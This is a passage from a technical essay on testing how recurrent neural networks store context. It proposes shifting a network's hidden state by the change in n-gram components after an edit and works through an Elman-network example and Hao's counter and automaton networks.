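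Wu and colleagues also used such replacements to help a network learn. The network had trained on the words "ABCD", "GHI" and "JKLMN", and then had to learn "ABCDLMN". Whenever it reached "D", they replaced its state with the typical state after "J" and its input with "K", which made it predict "L". It predicted the new sequence more accurately than an identical network without this help.

Replacing the whole state is a weak test of any decomposition. A recurrent network's next prediction depends only on its state and its input, so an exact copy of both must reproduce the prediction. The experiments show that an average or typical state is close enough to reproduce it too. Testing a split of the state requires replacing one part and leaving the rest, as Csordás and colleagues did when they found non-linear storage in GRUs. They note that researchers have mostly used such interventions on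 linear representations.

For n-gram components, the test would start partway through a text. Run the trained network to position $s$, and compute the context sum there for the original text and for a version with one word deleted or changed. Then shift the network's actual state by the difference:

$$h_s' = h_s + \hat h_s(\text{edited}) - \hat h_s(\text{original}).$$

One can test a decomposition by shifting the hidden state by the change in its components that an edit to the earlier text would cause. The network then reads the remaining words with its ordinary nonlinear update. If the components describe how the network stores its context, its output should match its output on the edited text. Deleting the first word removes just one component. Changing a later word also changes the matrix products in all the components that start before it, so the shift has to include those changes too.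 In an LSTM, one has to shift the cell state and the hidden state together.

In the one-unit Elman network with $u = 0.8$, the state after "not good" is 0.558, and removing the component for "not good" raises it to 0.714. When the network then reads "enough", its final state is 0.647, compared with 0.569 without the intervention and 0.669 when "not" is deleted from the text. The intervention therefore reproduces 78% of the effect of deleting "not".

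A random shift of the same length would be a useful comparison and should reproduce little of the effect. The exact differences between $H(\text{not good})$ and $H(\text{good})$ would trivially score 100%, because computing them involves running the network on the edited text. The components, however, could fail, because the token vectors and matrices come from the zero state alone.

On Hao's networks, the outcome of this test can be worked out from the weights. In the counter, removing a token's component from the cell leaves exactly the cell state the network would have had without that token. In the automaton, the component for "ab" is practically zero, so removing it changes nothing, while deleting "a" from the text changes the answer from "true" to "false". Nobody seems to have run this test on a trained GRU or LSTM.
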